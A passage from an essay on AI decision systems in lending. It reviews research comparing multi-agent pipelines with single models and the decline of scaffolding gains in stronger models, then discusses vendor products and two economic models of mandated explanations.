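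Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 further comparisons, though each used only 20 tasks. The statistical term behind the threshold is not significant under a stricter test, so the evidence for the exact figure is weak.

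The loan pipeline differs from all these teams because its stages are fixed and don't negotiate. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of coordination than about those of readable stages. But the finding about task structure probably applies to the loan pipeline too. Checks on an applicant's identity, income and existing debts can run in parallel, while a judgement that needs all three together is harder to divide.

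### What the follow-ups found

Many earlier studies made teams of agents look better than they were by comparing several model calls with one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies for this problem. In one of them, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a majority vote over five separate answers 74.7 per cent. The vote also cost less than the debate. Across the nine studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those advantages disappeared when the single model could answer several times. Teams did 4.2 percentage points worse on average than these stronger baselines.

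*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also fixed the amount of computation, giving one agent and five multi-agent designs the same budget of thinking tokens. Some of these designs were much closer to a pipeline, including one that worked in sequence and another that divided the question into parallel subtasks. The single agent matched or beat all five, unless it became bad enough at using the information in its context.

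The most negative result comes from customer service. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested a coordinator with a database agent and a policy adviser on airline, retail and telecom cases. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in one, with an average loss of 28 percentage points. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. But the coordinator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and when ordered to change data, the database agent failed to follow the order exactly about three quarters of the time. Yang and Shi report this flaw themselves. A better-built team would probably have lost by less.

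A bank may not need several agents to get separate steps. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) had one model carry out a workflow step by step in a single conversation. The single model did about as well as several copies of the same model, at a lower cost. The conversation would give a loan officer a readable output for each step. But each step can draw on everything earlier in the conversation, so the conversation is weaker evidence than the trace of a well-separated pipeline.

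Ordinary code can be cheaper still. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) compared a rule-based workflow, a single agent and a team of agents on 42 assignments each. In the first run, the rule-based workflow issued 24 outputs, the single agent 14 and the team 7. After revisions, all three issued 24 and followed the requirements equally well. Model charges were $0 for the rule-based workflow, $2.13 for the single agent and $5.63 for the team. These charges exclude the work of writing the rules, but a lender with a written lending policy has already done much of that.

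Some evidence suggests that splitting work between models can save money. *AgentBaton* (2026) describes a system in which one model starts a task and another finishes it. The best pairing solved 79.6 per cent of tasks at $1.60 each, while the best single model solved 75.2 per cent at $8.90. This supports Vendrov's idea that specialisation could make divided systems cheaper. This kind of division helps transparency less, because the system hands over wherever that seems efficient, which need not be at the boundary of a meaningful subtask.

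### Stronger models need less structure

Hand-designed stages help most when the model can't organise the work itself. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected software repair results for models running inside different scaffolds, the code and instructions that developers build around a model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent depending on the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2 to 77.6 per cent, and a scaffold of about 100 lines came within one percentage point of the best. Some narrowing is expected as scores rise, and the survey covers fewer scaffolds for the newer models. Still, a developer who had spent months on an elaborate scaffold would have lost most of its advantage within two model generations.

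Added structure can still improve a model's results. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) finds that procedures designed for the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 helped GPT-5.6 Sol, though it suggests that stronger models may increasingly work out their own. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote scaffolds that brought weaker models' performance closer to that of much stronger ones. Accuracy was higher where fixed code and rules answered more of the questions. The scaffolds helped less when the model receiving them was better, and they could spoil answers that were already right.

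A lender's pipeline that makes a cheap model good enough can pay for itself this year and become a burden once cheap models are good enough without it. A bank that expects to replace its model every year should be cautious about building many stages for accuracy alone. Stages for checking documents or applying a legal limit should last longer, because a better model doesn't remove the need for them.

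### What firms buy

Firms buy and build decomposed systems, usually for reasons other than transparency law, such as the control and reliability that Pan and colleagues' interviewees wanted. Developers of voice systems, for example, can chain three components, which turn speech into text, work out a reply and read it aloud, or they can use a single model that takes in speech and produces speech directly. The single model reduces delays and preserves information such as tone of voice.

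OpenAI sells both speech-to-speech models and the components for a chained pipeline. In its 2025 guide for developers, it recommended the chain to beginners and for structured work such as customer support, partly because the chain gives developers a transcript and more control. These reasons are plausible, although a vendor's advice isn't evidence of what sells best. A company handling complaints about telephone calls can read the transcript the system worked from and fix the transcription component if it made a mistake. The company could also transcribe a speech-to-speech model's calls afterwards, which might satisfy a duty to keep records, but that transcript would be a separate interpretation of the recording and might differ from the model's.

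Ought's research assistant, Elicit, became a separate company in 2023. Ought had described how it wanted a literature review to work: clarify the question, search for papers, check each one for relevance and bias, discard the weak ones, and combine the rest. Elicit sells tools for searching, screening and extracting data, and shows users passages from the papers that support its answers. The company presents these passages as a way to check its work, though users still have to read them.

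Elicit's customers have their own reasons to want separate steps. Researchers who publish a systematic review normally have to report how many papers they found, screened and excluded, and why. They could not do this with a tool that returned only a conclusion. These professional standards create a more specific demand for intermediate outputs than anything in Article 13 of the AI Act.

The two examples suggest that buyers who have to correct individual errors, or report the steps as part of their own work, would pay for readable stages even without a transparency law. Neither example shows that such a law changed what anyone bought.

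### Two economic models of mandates

The economics paper *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) asks whether regulators who can demand more transparency should do so. In its setup, a lender chooses a model that predicts repayment as accurately as possible, while a regulator also cares about something else, such as racial disparities or losses in a recession. The regulator can understand only a simple linear summary of the model, based on a few variables.

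It has two options. It can ban complex models and allow only those simple enough to understand fully. Or it can allow any model, provided that its simple summary meets the regulator's requirements. Write *f*ᴸ for the lender's preferred predictions and *f*ᴿ for the regulator's. When the two sides disagree about the predictions themselves, the second option is better for the regulator if

error in summarising (*f*ᴸ − *f*ᴿ) < error in summarising *f*ᴿ.

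Suppose the regulator's ideal predictions depend on hundreds of details, so a short summary misses many of them. If the two sides disagree only about home-equity credit lines, which look reassuring in good times and risky in bad ones, a short summary can still capture nearly all of the disagreement. The regulator should then control how the model treats those credit lines and leave the rest alone. A ban on complexity makes more sense if the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or if a simple model would be nearly as good.

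The summary also has to cover the right variables. Most explanation tools select the variables that best describe a model's average behaviour. Blattner and colleagues prove that the regulator should choose those that best describe the disagreement. If the regulator is worried about racial disparities, these are the variables that best predict an applicant's race, even if they matter little to the score overall.

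The test used about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables. A lender with no restrictions was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants from the majority group. A general-purpose summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points and a targeted one to almost zero, while the score remained a good predictor. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

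This is a strong argument for accepting targeted tests of an end-to-end model, but it rests on some generous assumptions. It assumes that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does, can enforce its requirements, and has identified the problem in advance. A regulator looking for racial disparities may miss another kind of unfairness. The "transparent" alternative is also weak, because it is a linear model with only a few variables. Rudin's two-layer model would be a fairer comparison, as would a pipeline with a readable table and an opaque score. Blattner and colleagues leave out regulation of the process behind a model, which they note could provide further tools. Their model also doesn't account for refused applicants who want to know about one misread payslip.

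Mohammadi and colleagues do include customers. In their model, two firms compete on quality, price and explanations, and customers differ in how much they value quality and in which kind of explanation suits them. A customer's benefit from a firm is

*θq* − *p* − *t*(1 − *ξ*)*d*,

where *q* is quality, *θ* is how much the customer values it, *p* is the price, *d* is the distance between the explanation the customer wants and the one the firm offers, and *t* is how much that distance matters. The regulator chooses *ξ*, the amount of explanation, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

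Suppose a customer's *d* is 0.2 at one firm and 0.8 at the other, and *t* is 10. Without explanations, poor fit lowers the product's value to the customer by 2 at the first firm and 8 at the second, so the first can charge up to 6 more and still win the sale if quality is equal. When *ξ* is 0.9, that advantage falls to 0.6. With full explanations it disappears, and the firms have to compete on price. In some conditions both firms then make losses and leave the market, so a rule meant to help consumers leaves them with no product.

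The paper's title is more alarming than its results. In general, a well-chosen mandate leaves society at least as well off as a voluntary scheme, and often better off. The harm comes from requiring *full* explanation under particular conditions. When customers care little about explanations, a mandate adds nothing, because both firms in the model are willing to offer them anyway. Without regulation, firms that compete mainly on explanations withhold some information, even though explaining costs them nothing.

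That last assumption limits how well the model applies to pipelines. Mohammadi and colleagues set the cost of explanations to zero because tools such as SHAP are free, and they rely on Rudin in assuming that explanations don't reduce quality. In their model, a pipeline therefore can't comply more cheaply or perform worse than an end-to-end system. The model also has only two firms and assumes that every customer buys from one of them, which fits lending poorly because lenders refuse some applicants. It treats an explanation as a product feature that customers like, but someone whose income the bank has misread could use an explanation to get the decision reversed. Full disclosure of that one figure would be worth far more to them than the model allows.
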